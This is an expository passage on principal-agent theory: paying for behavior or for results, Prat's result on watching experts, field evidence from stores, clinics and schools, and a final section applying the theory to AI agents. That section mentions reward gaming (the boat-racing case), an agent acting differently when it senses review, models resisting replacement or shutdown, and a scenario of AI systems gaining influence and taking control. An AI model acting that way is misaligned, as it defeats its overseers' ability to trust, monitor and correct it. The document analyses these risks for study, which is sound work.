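Outcome pay becomes less attractive when results depend more on luck, but more attractive when less is known about the right method. Autor likewise distinguishes uncertainty about outcomes from uncertainty about appropriate actions. People often call a project "risky" or "uncertain" without separating the two.

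Prendergast's result is usually presented as the opposite of Eisenhardt's prediction about outcome uncertainty, and it is for an observer who can see only that one project is riskier than another. But Eisenhardt's theory also favors paying for results when task programmability is low, as it is when the principal cannot say which method is right. The construction company's move from Canada to Armenia raises outcome uncertainty, which in her theory favors paying for behavior, and lowers programmability, which favors paying for results. Neither theory predicts which effect will be stronger. Prendergast removes the cost of risk from the model by assuming everyone is risk-neutral, and claims only that the effect of delegation can be large enough to outweigh that cost.

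Not knowing the right action can matter even when the agent knows no more than the principal. In a new firm, nobody may know what an employee should be doing next month. A contract that specified the employee's actions would need constant rewriting, while one tied to results could stay the same.

### Paying for both

A principal can often measure both behavior and outcomes to some extent, so the choice between the two contracts is partly artificial. Raith (2008), in *Specific Knowledge and Performance Measurement*, analyzes an agent who knows more than the principal about the consequences of its actions. Paying for inputs exposes the agent to the least risk, but only payment for output encourages the agent to use what it knows. Raith finds that the best contract generally uses both.

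The two-method example suggests why. A 20 percent share of output is enough to make learning worthwhile for the agent, but a share that also had to make the agent work hard might need to be 40 percent. Doubling the share would raise the cost of risk from 2 to 8, because that cost rises with the square of the share. A principal who can see whether the agent is working can pay a wage for that work and keep the share small.

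Baker's example makes the same point with no risk aversion at all. If the principal can see effort but not the circumstances, the best it can do with effort alone is to demand 7.5 every time. It could instead combine effort with the flawed measure:

| What the principal pays for | Average surplus |
|---|---|
| The measure only | 20 |
| Effort only | 28.1 |
| Effort and the measure together | 31.25 |

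The combined contract uses two rates, in a form that Autor derives. One applies to the average performance the principal would expect from the effort it saw, and the other to the gap between actual and expected performance. Here the first rate is 1 and the second is −1, so the agent loses money when the measure is higher than expected for its effort. The second rate is negative because a high reading in this example is a sign that effort was not worth much that day. The contract reaches the ideal surplus because there are only two situations and no noise, so the principal can tell which situation it was from the measure and the effort together. Real measures would do less well, but the ordering shows that a poor measure of results can still add something to a good view of behavior.

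### How watching can make an agent conform

In all of these models, the principal can tie pay to whatever it observes, and can at worst ignore the information. Many experts, such as fund managers and senior officials, work under looser arrangements and mostly want to look competent so they can keep their jobs. *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat 2005) shows that a principal who relies on such an expert can be worse off for observing what the expert does.

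Prat's abstract numerical example can be told as the story of an analyst who must either expand a business or wait. The market is equally likely to boom or stall. Expanding is right in a boom, and waiting is right in a stall. Half of all analysts are good. A good analyst always recognizes a coming boom but can only guess when a stall is coming, and a bad analyst always guesses. Analysts don't know which kind they are.

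Suppose the client sees the decision as well as how it turned out, and expects analysts to act on their honest reading of the market. The client's estimate of the chance that the analyst is good would then be:

| | Market booms | Market stalls |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst expanded | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Analyst waited | 0 | 1/2 |

Waiting never makes an analyst look better than expanding does, and in a boom it makes the analyst look much worse, because a good analyst would have foreseen the boom. So even an analyst who privately expects a stall will expand. Because every analyst expands, the decision carries no information. It is right half the time, and the client learns nothing about which analysts to keep.

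If the client sees only whether the decision succeeded, success raises its estimate of the analyst's ability to 3/5 and failure lowers it. The analyst therefore does best by following its own reading of the market, which makes the decision right 5/8 of the time. The client gets better decisions and learns more about the analyst's ability.

Watching analysts' decisions does harm only when one choice is much stronger evidence of ability than the other. If a good analyst could also recognize a coming stall at least three-quarters of the time, waiting would no longer look so bad, and analysts would act honestly even when observed. The client would then gain from seeing their decisions, because it would learn more about each analyst. But the client most wants to see a decision afterward in the cases where expecting to be observed would have distorted it. The client therefore has to commit in advance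 not to look, and may find that promise hard to keep.

A principal who sees results as well as actions puts less pressure on the agent to conform. An analyst who expands against its own judgment risks a visible failure only if the client eventually finds out what happened. Prat shows that the less often results come to light, the stronger the principal's reason not to watch actions. It follows that a principal should not learn of a decision before its consequences appear. Sweden's freedom of information law works somewhat like this, since citizens have no right to information about a public decision until the government has implemented it.

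This is consistent with Holmström's 1979 result that any informative signal can improve a contract, because his principal can commit to a pay schedule that uses the signal well, while Prat's can only form an opinion and act on it. As real-world evidence, Prat cites a 1992 comparison in which American pension funds did worse than mutual funds, even though professionals discuss strategy directly with pension fund managers and most mutual fund investors look only at yearly returns. The funds differ in many other ways, so conformity is only one possible reason for the gap.

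### Who keeps the surplus

The value of observing behavior can also depend on which party is the residual claimant, the one that keeps whatever is left after the agreed payments. Khalil and Lawarrée (1995), in *Input Versus Output Monitoring*, find that the principal should monitor inputs when it is the residual claimant and output when the agent is. Goodhue (1998), in *Input Control and Common Risk*, notes that this comparison assumes both kinds of monitoring are possible and cost the same.

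The result holds because the agent can gain by hiding its ability. Suppose output is the agent's ability plus its effort. Ability is either 1 or 1.5, and only the agent knows which. The principal wants effort of 1, which costs the agent ½.

If the principal keeps the output and can see effort, it pays ½ for effort of 1. An able agent gains nothing by posing as a less able one, because the extra output goes to the principal. If the principal can see only output, it must pay ½ for an output of 2 so that the less able agent will accept. An able agent can produce 2 with half the effort, at a cost of 0.125, and keep the remaining 0.375.

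Now suppose the agent keeps the output and pays the principal a fee, as a tenant farmer might. The less able agent can break even only if the fee is at most 1.5. If the principal can see only effort, an able agent can put in the same effort, pay the same fee, and keep its additional 0.5 of output. If the principal can see output, the able agent must limit its output to 2 to pay that fee, and gains only the 0.375 of effort it saves.

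| | Principal sees effort | Principal sees output |
|---|---|---|
| Principal keeps the output | 0 | 0.375 |
| Agent keeps the output | 0.5 | 0.375 |

Each figure is what an able agent gains by posing as less able, and the principal wants it low. The principal does best in the top left corner, which matches Khalil and Lawarrée's finding that a principal free to choose both arrangements will monitor input and keep the surplus. When the principal monitors output, who keeps the surplus makes no difference.

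Holmström and Milgrom reach a related conclusion about assets whose value is hard to measure, such as a brand or customers' goodwill. An agent who owns such an asset has a reason to maintain it, so tying pay strongly to current output won't make the agent neglect it completely. Such pay may even be needed to keep the agent from putting too much effort into the asset and too little into production. If the principal owns the asset, a bonus for output gives the agent a reason to run it down, so a flat wage is safer. They suggest this is why a magazine may pay a freelance writer by the word but a staff reporter by the month.

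## Evidence from human workplaces: surveys, pay records and field experiments

Researchers have tested agency theory on human workers in two ways. Some record which contracts employers choose and check whether the conditions the theory identifies predict those choices. Others assign contracts at random and measure how the work changes.

### Salaries and commissions in 54 stores

Eisenhardt's 1985 study took place in one suburban shopping center in the San Francisco Bay Area. She contacted all 95 specialty stores with less than 8,000 square feet of selling space and got usable answers from 54. Those 54 sold clothes, cameras, toys, shoes, cheese and sporting goods, and averaged about eight employees each. She chose retail because competition should push stores toward efficient contracts, and because shop staff turn over quickly and are rarely promoted, so Ouchi's alternative of relying on shared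 values would matter little.

Of the 54 stores, 33 paid a salary or an hourly wage. The other 21 based pay partly or wholly on each person's own sales, and commission made up at least 30 percent of pay in all of them. Eisenhardt used four of the theory's conditions to predict which stores paid commission. The F-value in the table shows how much each condition contributed to the prediction.

| Condition | What Eisenhardt measured | Stores leaned toward salary when | F |
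|---|---|---|---|
| Task programmability | Amount of service, customer's effort in choosing, minutes spent per buyer, length of training | the job involved less service | 27.8 |
| Ease of watching staff | Floor space, number of employees, salespeople per supervisor | managers could see more | 6.1 |
| Cost of measuring outcomes | Number of stores in the chain, private or public ownership | the chain was small | 4.7 |
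| Outcome uncertainty | Local competitors and business failure rates for that type of merchandise | the trade was riskier | 3.6 |

Sales are easy to count, so in Eisenhardt's study the cost of measuring outcomes was in practice the cost of administering commissions, which is a greater burden for a small chain. Because managers judged their staff by watching them and hardly ever used formal records, floor space and the number of supervisors served as proxies for information about behavior. When Eisenhardt asked managers how uncertain their business was, they could answer only vaguely, so she relied on outside figures on competition and failures instead.

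All four conditions worked in the predicted direction, but the evidence for outcome uncertainty was weak, passing only a lenient test of statistical significance. Together they classified 45 of the 54 stores correctly, or 83 percent, compared with 61 percent from guessing "salary" for every store. The price of the merchandise and the proportion of men on the staff, which earlier research had linked to salespeople's earnings, added almost nothing.

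The 83 percent probably overstates the theory's accuracy a little, because Eisenhardt fitted the formula to the same stores it classified. The more serious doubt is whether "programmability" measured only how easily a job can be scripted. A salesperson who spends half an hour with each customer has a job that is hard to script, but also has more influence over whether the customer buys. That influence would make a commission more useful even if the manager could write down exactly how to sell well. The measure doesn't separate these two explanations for why stores pay commission.

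The result for uncertainty may be weak because failure rates measure the risk to a whole line of business, while a salesperson on commission worries about how much their own sales vary from month to month. A shoe shop could have a high chance of closing within five years and still pay its staff fairly steady commissions.

Eisenhardt also found that chains too small to run a commission scheme tended to supervise their staff more closely, as the theory predicts if supervision and paying for results are substitutes. She also pointed out that salespeople on commission typically did not choose the stock, set the prices or plan the advertising, so the stores were tying pay to results that their staff only partly controlled.

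### Employees or outside representatives

A manufacturer that sells to other businesses can employ its own salespeople or use independent representatives, who are paid by commission. Anderson (1985), in *The Salesperson as Outside Agent or Employee*, studied this choice in 159 American sales districts of 13 electronic component makers. Firms were more likely to rely on supervision instead of commission when a salesperson's performance was harder to evaluate.

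Even with sales totals, an employer can't easily judge one person's contribution when several people work on the same account, or when this year's order depends on a relationship someone else built three years ago. Anderson's result therefore supports the prediction that employers pay for behavior when they can't judge results well.

*Integration of the Sales Force* (Anderson and Schmittlein, 1984) also found that firms were more likely to employ their own salespeople when performance was hard to evaluate. The same was true when the job required knowledge or relationships of little use to any other firm, especially if performance was also hard to evaluate. The theory being tested predicted that market uncertainty would strengthen the effect of this firm-specific knowledge, but the study found no significant evidence of that.

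Neither study isolates the effect of the form of pay. A firm that switches between employees and independent representatives also changes whether the agent takes orders, and may change who owns the relationship with the customer. That ownership affects the agent's incentives for the reasons Holmström and Milgrom gave.

### The evidence on risk

The formula for the best share of output, 1/(1 + rv), implies weaker incentives where results are noisier. Prendergast collected the studies that had tested this prediction and counted how they came out:

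| Agents | Studies | More risk, weaker incentives | More risk, stronger incentives | No significant relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executives | 11 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Sharecroppers | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Franchises | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 |

Only the first column of results supports the formula. Most of the executive studies tested whether managers hold a smaller share of their company when its returns are more volatile. The sharecropping studies tested whether farmers who work someone else's land for a share of the crop keep a smaller share when yields or profits vary more. The franchise studies tested whether a chain owns its riskier outlets and pays a manager, or sells the right to run them to a franchisee who keeps most of the profit. Seven other studies, on subjects including timber sales, natural gas contracts and gold mining in California, showed no systematic pattern.

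Counting studies is crude because it gives small and large studies equal weight and ignores effect sizes. Still, a better method seems unlikely to support the prediction for farming or franchising, where none of the eight studies supports it. Prendergast adds that if journals prefer results that confirm a theory, the few supportive studies may overstate the evidence for it.

One of the farming studies suggests a possible explanation. In 1971 C. H. Hanumantha Rao compared rice and tobacco farmers in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. Tobacco farmers were more likely than rice farmers to pay a fixed rent, which left them with the whole harvest and all of the risk. The risk model predicts that they would share the crop with the landlord instead, because tobacco yields were much less certain. Rao argued that tobacco farmers paid a fixed rent because they had more to decide. Land suited to rice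 is usually unsuited to anything else, and a 10 percent rise in the relative price of rice led farmers to plant less than 1 percent more of it. Tobacco farmers could respond much more to the market, and a fixed rent let them keep all the gains from responding well. This matches Prendergast's argument that principals delegate and pay for results when they don't know the right action.

The franchise records support other parts of agency theory much better. Eight studies measured how hard an outlet was for headquarters to monitor by its distance from headquarters, how sparsely populated the area was or whether there were no other outlets nearby. All eight found that chains were more likely to franchise outlets that were harder to monitor. Prendergast also cites two studies in which workers with more discretion were more likely to have performance pay.

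If risk matters mainly because it leads firms to delegate, it should predict which outlets a chain franchises but have little relation to the terms franchisees get. Francine Lafontaine's 1992 study, the only direct test Prendergast knew of, found that chains in riskier lines of business franchised more. It found no statistically significant link between risk and the royalty franchisees paid, but a single insignificant result is weak support because the study could have missed a real relationship.

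### What chosen contracts cannot show

All of these studies examine contracts that someone chose, perhaps badly. Eisenhardt did not compare the stores' sales or profits, so her results don't show that the 45 stores that fitted the theory benefited from doing so, or that the other nine made a mistake. Bad contracts can persist for some time, even though competition should eventually weed them out. A shop can survive with a mediocre pay scheme if its location is good, and many owners presumably pay whatever is customary in their trade.

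Risk, discretion and skill also tend to occur together. Prendergast's explanation for the missing effect of risk depends on the overlap between risk and discretion. Few data sets record how much discretion a worker has, so the effect of discretion on pay looks like an effect of risk.

How people are matched to jobs can distort the results in the same way. Suppose a cautious farmer with risk aversion of 1 grows a crop with variance 1, and a bolder farmer with risk aversion of 0.1 grows one with variance 4. The formula gives the cautious farmer 50 percent of the crop and the bold one 71 percent. A researcher who can't see their attitudes to risk would conclude that riskier crops go with stronger incentives. Yet switching from the safe crop to the risky one would lower either farmer's best share, from 50 to 20 percent for the cautious farmer and from 91 to 71 percent for the bold one. In a 2002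 study of sharecropping, Daniel Ackerberg and Maristella Botticini tried to correct for this matching, using farmers' wealth as a guide to how much risk they could bear. After the correction, wealthier farmers were more likely to rent, as the risk model predicts.

### Paying maternity clinics for care or for health

Random assignment avoids both problems because chance decides who gets which contract. Few experiments have compared the two contracts in the same job. *Different Strokes for Different Folks?* (Mohanan, Donato and colleagues, 2021) did so in private maternity care in rural Karnataka, in southern India. More than 90 percent of women there gave birth in a health facility, but many mothers and newborns still died, presumably because the care was poor.

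The researchers assigned 38 providers to a contract that paid for the care they gave (inputs) and 53 to one that paid for their patients' health (outputs). A comparison group of 44 got no incentive payments. According to *Designing Contracts for Healthcare Providers in India*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that runs randomized trials on poverty, the input contract covered five kinds of care, from pregnancy to the weeks after birth. The output contract paid for reducing heavy bleeding after birth, pre-eclampsia (a dangerous rise in blood pressure) and sepsis, with a bonus if none of the provider's newborn patients died. Both contracts rewarded improvement over a preset baseline, and a provider could earn up to about 150,000 rupees ($2,700), a little over 15 percent of a specialist's salary. All three groups received the same official guidelines on maternity care.

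About a year later the researchers surveyed the providers and 2,895 recent mothers:

| | Paid for inputs | Paid for outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in heavy bleeding after birth | 8.4 percentage points (23%) | 7.4 percentage points (20%) |
| Effect on sepsis, pre-eclampsia, newborn deaths | none found | none found |
| Average payment per provider | 13,850 rupees ($252) | 56,812 rupees ($1,033) |

With so few providers, the one-point difference in bleeding could easily be due to chance, but the difference in payments is much larger. Payments per provider came to about 1,650 rupees for each percentage-point reduction in bleeding under the input contract and about 7,700 under the output contract. J-PAL concludes that paying for inputs was more cost-effective.

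The output contract may have cost more partly because it paid for good results that would have happened anyway. For example, it paid a bonus to providers who had no newborn deaths. The survey reached about 21 mothers per provider, and Karnataka had about 25 newborn deaths per 1,000 births. At that rate, a provider with 21 births would have no deaths about 59 percent of the time without changing anything. Bonuses in the earlier model also cost more because success was possible without effort.

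A different baseline or bonus would therefore have changed the fourfold gap, so it isn't a general measure of what paying for results costs. The payments also exclude the cost of measuring care and health. The researchers measured both for the experiment, but a health ministry would have to compare the cost of checking each in hundreds of clinics.

Providers in both groups reduced bleeding in similar ways, such as by using more of the medicines that prevent it. The guidelines had already described good practice, so most providers gained little from the freedom to find another method. Sepsis rates had less room to improve because 99 percent of the comparison group already wore gloves. Providers felt that deaths after the birth depended mostly on what families did at home, and J-PAL suggests that those on the output contract may have concentrated on outcomes they could affect.

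Providers' qualifications made a difference only under output pay. According to J-PAL, bleeding under that contract fell by 11 percentage points more among patients of providers with advanced obstetric training than among patients of less qualified providers. Under input pay, the improvement did not depend on skill. The better-trained providers on output pay also seemed more likely to try new ways of delivering care. Prendergast and Raith would expect this of agents who know more than the principal. But Mohanan and colleagues say only that the qualified providers may have done better under output pay, which is sensible because the comparison splits a group of 53 providers.

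The same caution applies to the results on personality. Output pay cut bleeding by about 13 points among less conscientious providers but had no effect among the more conscientious, who perhaps were careful without a bonus. It also worked among providers less prone to worry but not among the more anxious. People who worry a lot may respond badly to pay that depends partly on luck, but the experiment did not measure risk aversion.

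### Paying students who don't know how to improve

Output pay relies on the agent knowing, or being able to find out, how to produce the result. Roland Fryer's experiments in more than 200 schools in three American cities, reported in *Financial Incentives and Student Achievement* (2011), suggest what happens when the agent can't. In Dallas, second-graders earned $2 for each book they read, provided they passed a short quiz on it. In New York, students earned money for their scores on a series of tests during the year, up to $25 a test for fourth-graders and $50 for seventh-graders. In Chicago, ninth-graders earned money for their course grades.

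On average, the effect on achievement was statistically indistinguishable from zero in all three cities. The only significant gain was among English-speaking students in Dallas, where the program paid students to read. The published results don't support the sharp contrast Fryer drew in his 2010 working paper, that paying for inputs raises achievement and paying for outputs does not. The cities differed in student age, payment size and subjects tested, and the estimates were too imprecise to rule out gains large enough to justify the modest cost.

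The payments excited the New York students. But when interviewers asked how they could earn more on the next test, the students talked about test-taking tactics, such as reading the questions more carefully. They didn't mention studying harder or asking a teacher for help. A bonus for a higher score is of little use to a child who doesn't know how to raise it, whereas a seven-year-old can follow an instruction like "read this book".

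Experiments with day-care workers in Indian slums support the same conclusion, but less consistently. *Performance-based incentives and community health workers’ outputs, a systematic review* covers three studies that paid workers for improving the weight of malnourished children. In the first, paying 100 rupees per improved child had a negligible effect by itself, as did giving mothers a recipe book. Combining the two cut the malnutrition rate from 43.0 to 38.8 percent in three months, which suggests that motivation and knowledge were each ineffective without the other. In a follow-up study, 100 rupees had no significant effect but 200 rupees cut malnutrition by about 5 percentage points, so the size of the payment mattered too. Paying for results could therefore work even for workers with far less training than obstetricians.

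### Paying teachers to turn up

Esther Duflo, Rema Hanna and Stephen Ryan tested paying teachers for a very simple behavior, coming to school, in *Incentives Work* (2012). They studied 113 small, single-teacher schools in rural Rajasthan, in northern India, which usually closed when the teacher was absent. The researchers gave about half of the schools, chosen at random, a camera with a tamper-proof date and time. A student photographed the teacher with the class at the start and end of each day, and the day counted if the pictures were at least five hours apart and showed enough children.

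Teachers in the comparison schools earned 1,000 rupees a month and were warned that poor attendance could lead to dismissal. Teachers in the camera schools earned 500 rupees for up to ten days of work in a month and 50 rupees for each further day. On unannounced visits, 42 percent of teachers were absent in the comparison schools and 21 percent in the camera schools. After a year, children in the camera schools scored 0.17 standard deviations higher on tests than children in the comparison schools.

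The unannounced visits showed no sign that paying teachers only for attendance led them to neglect their lessons, a risk that Holmström and Milgrom's model implies. Teachers in the camera schools were as likely as the others to be teaching when they were present, and the children got more lessons because school was open more often.

The cameras introduced both monitoring and pay that depended on attendance, and the pay formula helps separate their effects. Because pay couldn't fall below 500 rupees, a teacher who had missed most of the month could not earn more by coming in, although the camera would still record the absence. Attendance among these teachers jumped when a new month began and their days counted towards pay again. Monitoring alone can't explain the jump, because the cameras recorded attendance in both months. The floor on pay is a small example of limited liability, and it removed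 the incentive for the teachers with the worst attendance.

The experiment shows that paying for verified behavior can improve results. No school in the experiment paid for test scores, so there is no basis for concluding that attendance pay works better than test-score pay.

### Where the surveys and the experiments disagree

The two kinds of study agree most closely about behavior that is easy to specify and check. Stores pay wages for simple selling jobs that a manager can watch, and chains manage their nearby outlets directly. The Rajasthan teachers and the Karnataka clinics on input pay show that paying for behavior can also produce better results, which pay records alone could not establish. The findings on skill agree less closely. Eisenhardt's stores used commissions in jobs with longer training, and the better-trained providers in Karnataka seem to have gained most from output pay.

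Eisenhardt's survey and the New York experiment disagree about what to do when nobody can write down the right steps. Low programmability was Eisenhardt's strongest predictor of commissions, and learning is harder to script than selling shoes, so her result seems to recommend paying New York's students for their scores. But outcome pay works when the principal doesn't know the right steps and the agent does. Shops mostly meet the second condition because people who can't sell earn little on commission and leave, so a survey of stores finds commissions alongside salespeople who can use them. A school can't replace its students in this way, and an experiment that assigns contracts at random includes the people for whom the contract doesn't work.

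This difference can also make experiments understate the value of paying for results. A commission attracts people who expect to sell a lot, but an experiment that changes existing workers' pay for a year will miss most of that benefit.

The experiments do little to settle the argument about risk, because none of them tested the risk model directly by making results noisier for some agents than for others while keeping the task the same. The closest evidence comes from Karnataka, where providers apparently neglected newborn deaths, an outcome they thought they could hardly influence. The uncertainty seems to have affected which results they worked on, and a model with only one kind of effort leaves out that choice.

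## What changes in the theory when the agent is an AI system

When a shop uses an AI agent to handle refunds, an AI company has usually trained the model and sells the shop access to it. Someone at the shop decides what the agent may do with the shop's money. Training the model, selling access to it and setting the agent's permissions all involve delegation, but only the sale involves a contract in the ordinary sense.

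### Money, training and permission

| Principal | Agent | What plays the part of the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | AI provider | Money |
| Developer | Model in training | Training signal |
| User | Running agent | Permission to act |

The provider is a company, so its customer has an ordinary agency problem. A strong model costs more to run than a weak one, and the customer sees only the answers. Saig, Garbuz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* that a provider can save money by secretly running a cheaper model than the one the customer pays for.

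Training an AI model is less like employing a person. A developer scores what the model does and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Researchers call the score a reward, but the model can't save or spend it. Training changes the model itself, and the change lasts after the scoring stops, whereas a commission gives a salesperson a reason to sell more without changing what the salesperson likes.

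Training is normally over by the time a user runs the agent. The user can write instructions, grant or withhold tools, and approve or refuse particular actions, but none of this pays the agent or alters its parameters.

In Park's (2026) model, presented in *Behavioural feasible set*, the vendor's training limits how far anyone who uses the system can move its recommendations from their default through prompts. Reversing a recommendation that the system makes 99 percent of the time takes about three times as large a shift as reversing one it makes 90 percent of the time. Park also compared versions of Meta's Llama model from before and after the training that gives it its values. The later version was much less able to change its recommendation, even when the context gave it a legitimate reason to. A business that dislikes its vendor's choices can switch vendors, but it can't renegotiate those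 choices through prompts.

The right remedy therefore depends on which relationship has gone wrong. If the refund agent starts making mistakes, the provider may have switched to a cheaper model, the training may have rewarded the wrong behavior, or the shop may have given the agent too much access. Withholding payment from the provider directly addresses only the first of these problems.

### A veto works differently from a payment

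A bonus comes after the work, so it affects the work only if the agent expects it and changes its behavior in advance. An employee who must approve each refund before the agent issues it can veto a bad one even if the agent doesn't expect the veto and has no use for money.

Suppose one in a hundred of an AI agent's actions would cost the user $1,000, and a reviewer who sees every action beforehand stops four out of five of the harmful ones. The review cuts the expected loss from $10 per action to $2. A penalty imposed afterward could achieve the same reduction only by deterring the agent.

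But a veto can only remove options. Refusing a clumsy plan doesn't give the agent a reason to look for a better one, as a share of the profit would. The reviewer also has to judge the action before seeing its result. In Prendergast's example, headquarters didn't know which Armenian suppliers to trust, and it still wouldn't have known if it had to approve the manager's choices one at a time.

In *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, Su (2026) distinguishes three things an intervention can change: which actions are available to an agent, what the agent gains from them, and what it believes. A veto changes the available actions, and a bonus changes the gains. A veto with an explanation also gives the agent information it may use in its next attempt. If a developer later trains the model on records of approvals and vetoes, the vetoes also become part of a training signal.

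### Effort, risk and the power to refuse

Most of agency theory's assumptions about people carry over to the AI provider. Fewer carry over to the running agent.

| Assumption | AI provider | Running agent |
|---|---|---|
| Effort costs the agent something | Survives | Fails, because others pay for computing |
| The agent dislikes risk | May survive | Fails; the user's exposure to loss takes its place |
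| The agent can refuse the job | Survives | Fails as bargaining power; trained refusals remain |
| The agent's losses have a limit | Survives | Survives in extreme form: it can lose nothing |
| The agent's preferences are fixed | Survives | Fixed during a job, but set by training |
| The principal can't see actions | Survives | Often fails, but the reasons stay hidden |

In the linear model, a salaried agent makes no effort because effort is a burden to the agent. An AI system doesn't get tired, and the user or provider pays for its computing time. A flat fee therefore gives the system no reason to be idle, although it may give the provider a reason to cut the computing time.

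Kolt (2026), a legal scholar, argues in *Governing AI Agents* that incentives address motivation, but the problem with AI agents is often competence. For example, a customer-service agent that gives a wrong answer about an unfamiliar policy may be unable to work out the right one.

Risk aversion also doesn't apply to a running AI agent, because it has no income that could vary. Setting risk aversion to zero (r = 0) in the linear model makes observation worthless, but only because a risk-neutral agent can rent the job from the principal for a fixed fee and take on the gains and losses. A running AI agent has no money to pay that fee, so the gains and losses stay with the user.

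Outcome uncertainty still matters because the user is exposed to the losses. Eisenhardt predicts that a principal who fears risk will prefer to pay for results, but the reverse holds here. A user can't pass risk to the running agent, so fear of a large loss is a reason to check the agent's conduct before the damage happens, as in Ouchi's Apollo case. The provider might agree to cover some losses, but that would be a separate contract with a company that has money to lose.

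A human agent can turn the job down for a better offer, but a running AI agent has no competing offers. Models do refuse some requests, mainly because of their training, and a higher fee won't change that. For the user, these refusals are limits on what the product can do.

Limited liability still applies, in its strictest form. Kolt notes that AI agents don't by default value money or freedom, so fines and imprisonment don't obviously deter them. Developers could try to build agents that value these things, but this might backfire. Kolt cites the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who argues that an agent programmed to care about its own resources would have the conflicts of interest that agency law tries to solve. An agent that valued its freedom might resist being shut down.

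The worker in the earlier bonus example gained a surplus from having nothing to lose, but the running agent does not, because the user pays it nothing. The only problem for the user is that nobody can recover a loss from the agent.

### Giving the agent the right preferences

Economists usually take an agent's preferences as given and design pay around them. *Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) notes that developers can program or train the "utility" an AI agent acts on. If developers could get this utility exactly right, there would be no goal conflict to manage.

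*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains why developers should not expect to write a perfect reward function, the rule that scores an AI system's behavior in training. The paper compares the reward function to a contract. An agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas for $200 looks complete, but it doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop or a delivery of rotten peas. Reward functions can have similar gaps. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to collect points by circling around targets without finishing the race.

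Contracts and reward functions have gaps for similar reasons. Nobody can foresee every situation, working out the terms takes effort, and some things people care about are hard to describe or verify. A developer may also leave a gap on purpose, expecting to revise the reward after learning more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that faulty reward functions are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable."

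An AI system can have a conflict of interest with the developer who chose its goal, because the reward function the developer chose may differ from what the developer wanted. A system that has learned to pursue a faulty reward function can score well on it while acting against the developer's interests. The boat system did this without planning to deceive anyone.

People cope with incomplete contracts because law and custom supply the missing terms. A farmer who contracts to supply peas knows that they mustn't be rotten, and so does a court. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want AI systems to be able to fill gaps in a similar way. Modern language models can often state the unwritten rules because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen probably go too far in saying that AI agents lack an inherent layer of common sense and standards. However, a model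 may still not follow a rule that it can state.

Training a model's values serves the same purpose as schooling in Ouchi's clan control. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen argue for this "internal" alignment because someone who delegates a large coding project doesn't intend to review the code line by line.

The parallel has limits. A research laboratory hires people trained at many different schools, and their colleagues keep correcting them for years. A developer trains one model and gives copies to every customer, so a flaw in its values reaches all of them. Ouchi warned that clans cope badly with turnover, and an update can replace every copy of the model overnight. The shop whose refunds depend on the model's values also had no part in training it.

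### What a complete log leaves out

AI agents seem to weaken the assumption of hidden action more than any other. Kolt observes that developers can make agents record their activities automatically and in detail. A log might contain every command, file change and message, which is far more than most employers know about their staff's work. But the customer may not be able to learn from the log which model the provider ran, and even a complete list of actions doesn't show why the agent took them.

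Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, identify three sources of hidden information. First, an agent works from its own context window, the limited stretch of text it can take in at once, and its supervisor may not have read the same material. Second, people can inspect a model's parameters but can't easily work out what procedure they carry out. Third, the supervisor may be unable to see the agent's reasoning, or the agent may have produced its explanation after the decision. They mainly consider AI supervisors that hand subtasks to other AI agents, but a human supervisor faces the same obstacles. Kolt also warns that the reasoning steps a model writes out may not accurately reflect how it works.

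Suppose the log shows that the refund agent verified the customer's identity before each of 200 refunds. The agent may always do this. It may do it only for large refunds, and all 200 were large. Or it may do it only when there are signs that someone is reviewing its work. The log would be the same in all three cases.

Applied to an agent's disposition instead of its effort, Holmström's informativeness principle implies that a signal is useful only if it adds information about that disposition. Another thousand large, reviewed refunds wouldn't add any, but one small refund with no sign of a reviewer might. Disposition is easier to test in AI agents because a developer can run the same model on altered cases, which an employer can't do with a worker.

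The agent's reasons matter more for deciding whether to let it handle the next refund alone than for deciding whether a past refund was correct. Reading the log also takes work. Kolt expects fast agents working at large scale to be costly to monitor, and points out that AI monitors could fail in the same ways as the agents they watch.

### How far the economic results reach

Rauba and colleagues argue that agency theory fits whenever an AI system has both private information and goals that conflict with its principal's. Part of their evidence for conflicting goals is a set of simulations in which a model learned that it was about to be replaced. These simulations show that conflict can arise, but not how often it does in ordinary work. To illustrate a remedy, they describe an employer who pays a gold miner a bonus for finding gold. A model would need some reason to value such a bonus, so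 the theory may describe the problem well even when its usual remedy can't be applied directly.

The economist Robin Hanson, in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, used the same literature to argue against a forecast by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, in which AI systems game the standards that people set for them, gain influence and eventually take control. Hanson argued that this would require *agency rents* far larger than the literature supports. Agency rents are the gains an agent makes because its principal can't monitor it perfectly, such as the surplus of 6 that the worker kept in the bonus example.

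In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, Carlier and Davidson (2020) found little evidence either way in that literature. In Christiano's story, the worst losses come when AI systems use the influence they have gained to act outside the tasks people gave them. Models of agency rents don't cover what agents do with their gains.

The literature is even less informative about accidents, in which an AI system does something harmful that nobody had thought of. Nearly all the models rule out such surprises by assuming that the principal knows every action open to the agent. Gabriel Carroll's 2015 result on linear contracts is an exception, but it relies on the agent earning a share of output, and a running AI agent earns none. The share protects the principal because any unexpected action the agent prefers must also produce a reasonable amount of output.

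Carlier and Davidson raise other difficulties. After searching and asking several contract theorists, they found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. Results often change when the assumptions change slightly. Most models also assume that someone can enforce the contract, which might not be true of very powerful AI systems. A reader objected that no court is needed if the "contract" is the motivation built into the AI. The objection holds, but only if training produces the motivation the developer intended.

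These objections are weaker for the refund agent than for a system that could outwit governments. The shop can't foresee everything the agent will do, but it can decide which tools the agent has. An agent that can issue refunds only up to $100 and can't reach the payroll system has a much shorter list of possible actions. Restricting permissions brings the situation closer to what the models assume.

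### Paying for a closer look at the provider's work

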